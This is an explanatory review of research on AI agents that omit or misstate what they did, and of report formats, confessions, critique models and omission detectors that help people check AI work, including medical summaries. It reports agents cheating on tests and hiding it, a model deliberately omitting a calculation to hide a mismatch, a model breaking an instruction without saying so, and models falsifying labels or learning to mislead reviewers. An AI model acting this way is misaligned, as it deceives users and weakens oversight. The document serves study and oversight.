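*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested models on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly because a test contradicted the instructions. Three models cheated in a total of 264 episodes and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of them (27%). A model that has cheated can truthfully report that all tests pass and mislead the user only by omission. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes and reported the contradictory test in 238 of them, so some current models can give a full account.

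*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In 681 runs, agents exploited a shortcut, and in 291 of these (43%) they identified it in writing but presented it as a successful strategy. These agents knew what they had done, but some may not have understood that it was cheating.

The clearest evidence of deliberate omission comes from a model's written reasoning. Anthropic describes a multiple-choice accounting question on which Opus 5 calculated 3,300, which was not an option. It chose 3,600 instead, reasoned that a full breakdown would expose the mismatch, and wrote, "So I'll omit the detailed current liabilities total." Its answer presented 3,600 as the result of the calculation.

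Deliberate omission therefore happens, but none of these studies measured what share of omissions is deliberate. The evidence is still useful to users, because in the file reviews, agents that didn't disclose a gap missed more defects than agents that had no gap, whatever their reasons for not disclosing it.

### Fields at the end of a task

The easiest remedy is to give the agent a list of items that its final message must include. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, recommends listing the files changed, the checks that ran and their output, unresolved limitations, and every side effect outside the project. A user could also ask what the agent did not do, what it assumed, and where it departed from instructions. Agents seldom volunteer this information. Only 5% of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted were about something the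 agent had not done.

A required field makes it harder for an agent to leave information out, but the agent still decides what to write in it. Smyth and colleagues in effect required such a field by asking every agent how it had scoped its review. They had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the agents would have omitted more without the request.

A stricter field might affect some models more than others. In its incomplete reviews, Grok 4.6 was silent about the gap 66% of the time and made a false claim 10% of the time. Claude Opus 5 was never silent, but it falsely claimed a complete review 59% of the time. If the form included the question "Which files did you not open?", Grok would have to answer, but it might falsely write "none".

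Entries that admit a problem seem more reliable than entries that report success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the logs, the delivered files and the feedback they received. These records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but the pattern fits the disclosure game, because an agent has little to gain by inventing a failure. A user who is short of time can accept the admissions and check the entries marked "complete" or "none".

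Some fields are much easier to check than others:

| Field | Record to check it against | What a true entry can still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | The files before and after the work | Changes outside the project |
| Files read | Log of the text the agent saw | Whether it read closely |
| Checks run | Commands and their output | Checks it should have run |
| Effects outside the project | Commands and network requests | Later consequences |
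| Work not done | The user's request, item by item | Needs that the request did not mention |
| Departures from instructions | The instructions and the log | Breaches the agent has explained away |
| Assumptions | Usually none | Assumptions the agent did not notice |

The row on departures is based on a case reported by Anthropic. A near-final version of Opus 5 used a command to fetch a web page, although its instructions prohibited this. It had reasoned that the ban did not apply to its situation, and it did not tell the user. A model that reasons this way could leave the departures field blank, so the user should also compare the log with the rules herself.

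### Linking claims to the log

A format can also require each claim to cite the log entry that supports it. "I pushed the changes" must cite a push command, and "The bug is fixed", which is a claim about an outcome, must cite the check that confirmed the fix. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that about a third of the claims they extracted were about outcomes, and they suggest flagging any outcome claim that has no such check in the log.

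A report can cite a real log entry that doesn't support its claim. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent fixed a bug and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The log contained a healthy result, but for an older version without the fix. In another case, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated client and assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung as soon as she tried it. Each citation should therefore include the version checked and the test conditions.

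Claims with enough detail behind them are fairly easy to check. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares reports with logs. It flagged 87% of unfaithful claims and 2% of faithful ones. When the same model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it flagged 60% and 4%. The team defined the types of error, labeled the test reports and built the detector, so it might do less well against other people's labels.

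A detector that starts from the agent's claims will miss anything the agent did not mention. To find omissions, a detector has to start from the log and check whether the agent's message covers each important event. *Low-Cost Assays* includes such a check, which counts the runs in which an agent executed a destructive command and never mentioned it.

The list of such events can be short. Commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders, made up 1,148 of the 355,942 actions in the data that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, or about one for every five sessions. The logging software could automatically add these commands and the latest result of each test to the message, so the agent could not omit them.

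Software can also compare the work with the request. *StructAgent* (2026) treats an agent's statement that it has finished as a proposal to be checked. In one task, an agent had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences and declared the task complete after filling in only eight. The software rechecked the table, rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 were there. This works when the request contains a list that software can count, but not for a request such as making a website easier to use.

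### A separate report after the answer

Training may be one reason agents hide gaps. Smyth and colleagues suggest that, during training, a grader may give a lower score to a message that admits partial coverage than to one that claims completeness. For example, if a grader gave 10 points to work that looked complete and 6 to the same work with an admitted gap, the agent would lose 4 points by admitting the gap.

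A possible remedy is to ask the agent for a second report after its answer and reward the two separately. The answer gets its score before anyone considers the second report, which is scored only for accuracy. In the example, the agent keeps its 10 points whatever it admits, and earns extra by admitting the gap. If admitting the gap could lower the answer's score, the agent would again have a reason to hide it.

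OpenAI introduced self-reports of this kind in December 2025 and called them "confessions". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists them among methods that could help people detect misbehavior as models' written reasoning becomes less informative.

A separate reward for confessions works only where the grader can check whether they are true. The grader can check a confession about skipped tests against the log, but it has no record of the agent's unstated assumptions. Rewarding confessions about those assumptions for sounding plausible may teach the agent to write plausible confessions, whether or not they are true.

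According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI also reduced false claims by an earlier model, o3, by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete reviews. This is weak evidence against the training method, because the reviews, unlike the training tasks, were possible to finish, and the researchers had no version of the models without such training for comparison.

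Asking a model about its work afterward does not guarantee a true answer either. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task that involved labeling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When a human asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld corrections. OpenAI reports that Apollo does not consider the low rate substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because Astra's reasoning so often showed that it knew it was in a test.

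An agent also can't confess to a mistake it has not detected. If it wrongly concluded that it pushed the changes to the right place, its second report will repeat the error. Yang and colleagues studied cases in which agents admitted their errors after users challenged them. Because the researchers chose the cases for those admissions, the cases can't show how often a challenge succeeds.

Anyone who tests confessions should also count the false ones, just as anyone who tests a warning has to count false alarms.

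### Developers' reports on their models

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing the tests they ran and the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for one part of these documents, the tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its three lead authors each started from an earlier checklist and independently added common shortcomings they had seen in recent reports. They revised the standard after expert reviewers commented. A report earns 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partially satisfies and 0 for the rest.

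A total score can hide what is missing. Suppose a standard has ten criteria. A report that satisfies five and ignores the other five scores 5, and so can a report that partially satisfies all ten. Readers need the score on each criterion to see that the first report has five complete gaps. Even a perfect score would show only that the developer described its tests fully, and the tests might still be poor.

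*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The reports predate the standard, so the comparison can identify their weaknesses but can't show whether the standard leads developers to fix them.

Developers also choose which of several scores to publish. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of Astra included the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Choosing the best of several settings raises the published score even if the setting makes no difference. For example, if a model averages 70 at each of five settings, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2, the best of the five will average about 72.3. Readers can learn the selection rule from the note, and knowing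 the rule helped people a lot in the urn experiment, but readers also need the score at each setting. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune that Astra's system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran the evaluations.

OpenAI publishes a dated change log with the card. In an entry from September 22, 2026, it reported revising Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. Readers who relied on the first scores can therefore find out that those scores were wrong.

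Laws now cover some of this reporting. Anthropic says it is subject to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and to the code of practice for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. Its compliance document describes its procedures for assessing and reducing systemic risks, but to judge a particular test result, readers also need the kind of detail that STREAM specifies.

### One model with three time horizons

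In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much a single headline figure can hide. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half of the time. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon depended on what METR did with such runs:

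| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

An invented example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model attempts eight tasks of the same length, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 25% (2 out of 8) if cheating counts as failure, 75% (6 out of 8) if it counts as success, and 50% (2 out of 4) if the evaluators leave those runs out. Under these three rules, tasks of this length are respectively beyond, within and exactly at the model's time horizon.

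*AgentEval* (2026) proposes a report format that would help here. Evaluators give the success rate among the cases they could decide, alongside the coverage, which is the share of all cases they could decide. They also list the reasons the other cases remain undecided. If the cheating runs count as undecided, the success rate and the coverage in the example are both 50%. A reader can then calculate that the success rate across all cases is between 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, if every undecided case failed, and 25% + 50% = 75%, if every one succeeded.

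METR published all three figures and warned that none was a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Publishing only the result of its standard method would have misled even careful readers, because the confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours excludes both other estimates. The interval allows for chance variation in the results but not for the choice of counting rule.

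METR also explained that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post because the evaluation used confidential information. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. A format for outside evaluations could include a field for who was able to remove material, since readers need to know this to interpret anything missing from the report.

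### What readers do with the formats

These studies measured what agents and developers wrote. None tested whether a particular format changes readers' judgments of the same work. The file reviews by Smyth and colleagues would suit such a test because the logs show which reviews were incomplete. One group of readers could see the agent's original message, and another the same message with a list of unopened files added by the software. Researchers would then compare how many incomplete reviews each group accepted and how many complete ones it rejected.

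The closest evidence comes from three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarize. People found basic logs of an agent's actions cumbersome to check, and an interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. A message with every field filled in might also make users more confident in a report that still leaves something out.

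## Helping people find errors and omissions in AI outputs

Agents often fail to mention the gaps in their work, so a reviewer also has to examine the work itself. A critique model, an AI system that writes criticisms of an output, can point out possible problems. Other software can highlight doubtful passages, link each statement to its source, or compare the output with the source to find what is missing. Much of the recent evidence on omissions comes from medicine, where AI systems draft consultation notes, replies to patients and summaries of patients' records.

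### Why a missing fact is hard to check

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) notes that an omitted fact leaves nothing in the output to verify. If an AI summary states that a patient is allergic to penicillin, the reviewer knows what to look for in the record and can quickly check the claim. If the summary leaves out a real allergy to clindamycin, every sentence in it may be correct, and the reviewer will notice the gap only if she expects a summary to cover allergies or compares the summary with the record.

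Looking for omissions takes more work than checking what a summary says. A summary with 20 statements needs 20 checks, but to find everything it left out, a reader has to read the whole record and decide which facts belonged in the summary. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used the notes from 5,000 hospital stays, which averaged about 580 sentences per stay.

AI models also have difficulty noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 test called AbsenceBench, in which models were given an original document and an edited copy. The models were good at finding inserted text, but they scored 56.9% lower on average at finding deleted text. One suggested cause is that models work by attending to pieces of text, and a deletion leaves nothing to attend to. Marking where text had been removed helped the models, much as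 a blank field helps a human reader. But someone checking an ordinary summary does not know where to put the markers.

### How often AI systems leave things out

Omissions are common in AI-written medical text, and several studies found more of them than false statements. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations (statements that the record does not support). They also cite an evaluation in which 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency department visits contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations. Fox and colleagues report that omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of errors in three audits of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note.

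AI advice has gaps too. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested AI recommendations for treating strokes and found an omission rate of 38.5% for a single model and 24.5% for a system that divided the work among several agents. According to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics found that AI-drafted replies often missed clinical context.

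These percentages depend heavily on what the researchers counted. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Different models and tasks explain some of that range, but Fox and colleagues cite a study in which the rate on the same 100 notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers changed the criterion. Omission rates probably depend even more on the definition, because a good summary deliberately leaves out most of the record. Many omissions also do little harm. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 visits, individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

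### What reviewers catch without help

PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, planted errors in four of the drafts, and checked whether the physicians removed the errors from the replies they "sent". Depending on the error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately fix it, according to epocrates.

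Fox and colleagues report that physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Physicians who write such replies every week may have a clear idea of what one should contain, which would make a gap easier to notice. However, the physicians missed most errors of both kinds, and the experiment had only four planted errors, too few to detect a moderate difference between the two.

In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, a figure Fox and colleagues consider optimistic. In a third study, 12 radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of the missing words in reports, averaging 61.8%. This task was easier because the surrounding text can reveal that a word is missing.

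### Critique models that help people find flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of critique models at OpenAI. People read a passage and a summary of one aspect of it, such as a story's setting, and listed as many flaws as they could find. Half the time they also saw eight criticisms written by a model, and could accept, edit or ignore each one. In one example, the story was set in the video game Minecraft, but the summary placed it in a medieval kingdom. The criticism was that the summary should have mentioned the game.

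The researchers asked some people to write summaries containing a flaw that would be hard to detect. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The writers of these summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid, and found that 73% were valid without help and 71% with it. Because reviewers made more criticisms with help, the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

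Help from the model increased criticisms about coverage the most. That may be because the model had the whole passage, while the researchers had told reviewers to read only as much of it as they needed. Reading only part of a passage is a poor way to find omissions. The result is encouraging, but the 45% is not a detection rate for omissions alone, because the planted flaws could also be of other kinds.

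McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critique model called CriticGPT on code that ChatGPT had written and contractors had altered by inserting subtle bugs. The contractors recorded each bug, so the researchers knew what a good critique should find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although these reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

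The critic also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. People working with the critic wrote much more comprehensive reviews than people working alone, and they invented bugs at a higher rate than people alone but a lower rate than the critic alone. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the critic to be more thorough or more accurate, but did not know which balance would be best.

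They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not about code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic identified a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in hand and found a serious problem 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down as heavily only 6% of the time. Part of the gap may arise because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had identified a problem.

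CriticGPT had to attach each comment to a passage quoted from the answer. A critic can still point out an omission by quoting a nearby line and writing that something should follow it, but this format directs its attention to what the answer contains.

People who work with a critic may also rely on its list. Contractors often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. If reviewers treat a critique the way people in the car experiment treated an incomplete list of causes, they could miss whatever the critic missed. Neither OpenAI study tested this directly, for example by comparing how often people found flaws the critic had overlooked with and without its help.

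### When training rewards convincing answers

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This gives the first model the same kind of incentive as the sender in the number game.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of RLHF on reviewers. In one task, 35 reviewers had three minutes to read a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's answer and its argument for it. In another, ten programming students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

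Training the model made people approve more of its work but hardly improved the work. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and the type of training. Reviewers also accepted more wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On the reading task, the share they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On the programming task, it rose by 18.3 points. With the first reward, reviewers' overall error rate on the reading task rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

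Reviewers' comments suggest how this happened. On the reading task, the model had learned to support wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. Receivers in the disclosure experiments often overlooked the kind of selection involved in cherry-picking. On the programming task, reviewers usually wrote two or three simple tests. The researchers had imitated this by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests available, and the model learned to write incorrect programs that passed reviewers' tests.

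The models were small even for 2024, and the reviewers had little time, so the figures do not show how often current systems mislead careful reviewers. But the experiment shows that an output can become harder to review without anybody intending it. Critique models are also trained on people's ratings, so they can develop the same problem. McAleese and colleagues say they planted bugs partly because raters may not notice an important issue that a critique leaves out.

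### Asking a current model what is missing

A cheap way to check AI notes is to have a second model, which developers call a judge, compare each note with its source and flag problems. Fox and colleagues tested whether judges could detect omissions in notes of medical consultations. The lead author works at Composo, which uses one of the tested judges in its own evaluations.

They first made notes with known errors. They used transcripts to list the facts established in each consultation, then corrected the note to match the list. They removed one fact from 293 copies and added or altered something in 202 others. Each flawed note therefore had a correct version that differed only in the planted error.

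The main measure was how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than its twin, counting a tie as half. A judge that cannot tell them apart gets 0.5. Across eight versions of the judge, results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, and from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

A reviewer doesn't have a version of the note without the omission to compare with, so the researchers also tested single notes. Two versions of the detector, which answered yes or no about accuracy and completeness, flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the notes without them. The other versions flagged fewer notes of both kinds and were no better at telling them apart. Asking eight times instead of once and changing the wording or answer format did not produce a usable detector.

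Fox and colleagues tested a general instruction to look for gaps on 300 medical texts, about half of which contained a wrong statement. When they added a request to check completeness to the judge's prompt, the judge flagged 96.8% of the texts with errors instead of 87.8%, but it also flagged 72.9% of the correct texts instead of 52.8%. Its ability to separate the two groups did not improve. The request mostly made the judge more likely to flag any text, much as a general warning makes human readers more suspicious. None of the texts had omissions, so the test shows the harm the instruction can do but not whether it helps find gaps.

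The judges in the main experiment ran without extended reasoning, to match what companies can afford when they check many notes. Stronger settings or models may do better. A judge based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not run with reasoning off, flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and 2% of clean notes. It was still much better at finding additions and alterations (a score of 0.96) than omissions (0.68).

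### Listing the facts first

Detection improved when Fox and colleagues divided the task. In one method, a model lists the facts in the transcript before it sees the note, and grades the importance of each. The method then uses a separate question to check whether each fact is in the note, and flags the note if any critical fact is absent. A second method uses a single prompt, found by an automated search, that gives similar instructions.

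Dividing the task replaces one general question about what is missing with many questions about whether specific items are present. "Is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to look for, but "Does the note mention the clindamycin allergy?" names the item. The second method also needed a reasoning budget, since the same prompt without one scored only 0.55 on omissions, close to chance.

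Fox and colleagues then tried the methods on 261 real notes written by three commercial AI scribes. A panel of AI models had verified an omission in 87 of the notes. The table shows the share of notes with omissions that each method flagged and, in brackets, the share of notes thought to be clean that it flagged.

| Method | Planted omissions | Real omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% (6.5%) | 29.9% (9.8%) |
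| Fact list, with a check for each fact | 24.6% (2.7%) | 51.7% (22.4%) |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% (6.2%) | 85.1% (44.2%) |

False alarms rose sharply on real notes, partly because real notes are less complete. The fact-list method found an average of 2.0 missing facts per real note, compared with 1.1 per planted one. The panel may also have overlooked some omissions, so some flags counted as false alarms were probably correct. After the researchers raised the threshold for a flag, the single prompt caught 32.2% of real omissions with 5.2% false alarms, still better than the ordinary judge. They chose that threshold after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new notes.

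The fact-list method also shows the reviewer which fact is missing. In 34 of the 45 real notes with omissions that it flagged, it identified the same omission as the panel. A physician examined ten planted-error cases where the fact-list method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which result came from which, and agreed with the fact-list method every time. However, this physician was one of the researchers, and ten cases is a small sample.

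Both methods failed when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, a finding might be missing from the examination section while the doctor's conclusion still refers to it. In a held-out set of notes, the fact-list method flagged none of 33 such cases. Whether these count as omissions is debatable, but a colleague who reads only the examination section would not see the finding.

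### A ranked list for the reviewer

The fact-list method relies on a model to judge which facts matter, whereas OmitEHR learns this from hospital summaries written by doctors. Lin and colleagues trained it by comparing each summary with the notes behind it to see which sentences from the notes the doctors had used. Given a new patient's notes, OmitEHR ranks the sentences by how likely a doctor would be to include them. It then uses a model to find which of the top 100 the AI summary does not cover, and lists those for the reviewer.

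Two clinicians examined the ten highest-ranked suggestions for each of 25 hospital stays, without knowing which system had produced them. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, compared with 3.3 when an AI judge had done the ranking. Checking a summary took less than 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13.

Both clinicians therefore judged about 44% of the suggestions to be false alarms. That rate may be acceptable, because a reviewer can quickly reject a bad suggestion if the screen shows the original sentence. But the study did not measure how many omissions the tool missed. The tool checks only 100 of several hundred sentences, so the reviewer never sees anything it ranks low. It also relies on doctors' past summaries, so if doctors habitually leave out something important, the tool will learn to treat it as unimportant.

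The study also did not test whether reviewers with the list produce better summaries than reviewers without it. The clinicians judged individual suggestions, each with a short AI-written explanation that could make a weak suggestion look better than it is.

### Which aids can show a gap

Other aids start from either the output or the source. Highlighting words where a model's uncertainty was high starts from the output, so it may lead a reviewer to a doubtful dose or date but can't mark an allergy that the output leaves out. If highlighting works like Conlon's reminders, it could also draw attention away from everything unmarked.

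Links from each statement to its source have the same limitation, because a fact that the summary omits has no link. They make false statements faster to check, since the reviewer can open the passage and compare, and having the record close at hand may help her notice other things in it. Software could also show the record with every passage that the summary does not cover highlighted. OmitEHR does a version of this, showing only the omitted passages that a doctor would probably have included.

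Rubrics can help if they make the reviewer decide in advance what matters. When Fox and colleagues asked two AI models to grade the importance of the same details, the models agreed little more than they would by chance. Two other models that used a written rubric agreed much more, scoring 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But reviewers still have to find omissions before they can grade them with a rubric. A judge that wrote its own checklist of about 25 items for each consultation scored 0.65 on omissions, barely better than the best judge without one.

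A reviewer could also write down what she expects before she sees the AI's answer. For a summary, she would read the record and list the five or ten facts any summary must include, then check the AI's summary for each one. The fact-list method has a model do the same, which is some reason to think it would work for people. The reviewer's version takes much longer than reading the summary alone, so it would suit a few important cases better than a long queue.

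The table compares aids that researchers have tested. The first two rows give results for people using the aid, and the last two give results for software alone. The false-alarm figures can't be compared directly because some are shares of criticisms or suggestions and others are shares of clean notes.

| Aid | What it was tested on | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques of summaries | Planted flaws of any kind | 45%, against 27% without | 29% of criticisms, against 27% |
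| Critiques of code | Bugs | More thorough reviews than people alone | More invented bugs than people alone |
| OmitEHR's ranked list | Omissions | Not measured | 44% of suggestions |
| Fact list with a check for each fact | Planted omissions | 24.6% of notes | 2.7% of clean notes |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | Planted omissions | 36.9% of notes | 6.2% of clean notes |

None of these studies tested whether highlighting, source links or writing an answer first helps people find omissions. An aid that helps people catch false statements may not help them notice gaps. The interface for agents' logs described earlier raised people's confidence more than their accuracy, and a summary full of working links could do the same.

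Critics can also report omissions that do not exist. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The study includes 37 cases where an AI reviewer said the paper lacked something it contained, sometimes in another section or the supplementary material. The researchers attribute these errors to the length of the material, since an AI reviewer that runs out of room summarizes what it has read and loses details. A person can usually refute such a complaint by searching the paper, which is easier if the critic has to name the exact fact it could not find.

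### When errors are rare

Like the auditors' software, an aid for reviewers may raise mostly false alarms when few outputs contain errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 notes lack a critical fact. At the rates for planted omissions, the fact-list method flags 12 of those 50 and about 26 of the 950 complete notes, so only about a third of its flags are right. At the rates for real notes, it flags 26 of the 50 and about 213 of the complete notes, so about one in nine of its flags is right. If half of the notes lacked a critical fact, 70% of the flags would be right even at the rates for real notes.

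In the first case, the reviewer would learn little from a missing flag. Of the 962 unflagged notes, 38 (about 4%) would still lack a critical fact, compared with 5% before the check, so she would have little reason to read an unflagged note less carefully.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, psychologists who study visual search have found. In such searches the right answer is nearly always "nothing here", so people may stop looking sooner or want stronger evidence before they report a target. The same could happen to someone who has approved 200 good AI summaries in a row, although reading a summary differs from searching a picture and may suffer in other ways.

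In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, 4 of the 18 drafts shown to physicians (22%) contained an error. If errors are rarer in practice, and if readers miss rare errors more often, as people do with rare targets in visual search, the physicians probably caught a larger share of errors in the experiment than they would at work.

### Planting test cases

Real weapons are rare in airport baggage, so security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of some bags and then tells the screener that the item was artificial. Screeners see targets more often and get feedback that real bags seldom provide. An organization could do the same with AI outputs by removing a fact from some summaries and then telling reviewers what was missing.

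Planting omissions also lets a manager measure how well reviewers catch them. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 summaries a week and two of them lack an important fact. If she finds only one, nobody knows she missed the other. If the manager adds ten summaries with planted omissions each week, 12 of 210 summaries (5.7%) contain an omission, and after four weeks the manager has 40 planted omissions to check her results against. If she caught 20 of those, her true detection rate for such cases is probably between 35% and 65%.

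The studies of AI outputs used planted errors to train critics and to measure detection, but none tested whether planting errors makes reviewers better at catching real ones. It may not, because reviewers could learn to recognize planted errors by some accidental feature, such as an awkward join where a sentence was removed.

Making a convincing omission is also harder than deleting a sentence, because a note may state the same fact more than once. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their notes appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the failures still contained the fact or no longer read naturally. The bugs that McAleese and colleagues inserted were harder to catch and more severe than the ones models make on their own. A reviewer's score on planted cases may therefore be better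 or worse than her score on real ones.

The queue also needs complete summaries, so that the manager can count false alarms, but complete summaries are hard to find. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with the consultation transcripts and found that, by their standard, every note had at least one material discrepancy. Even after they repaired the notes, the fact-list method flagged one of 47 clean notes in a held-out test for omitting the patient's age. The physician agreed that the age was missing but did not consider it critical. A manager who treated ordinary notes as complete would mark careful reviewers down for noticing real gaps.

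A planted omission in a real patient's summary could also do harm if it stayed there. The software has to restore the missing fact as soon as the reviewer finishes, whether or not she noticed it was missing, and prevent anyone else from using the summary before then.
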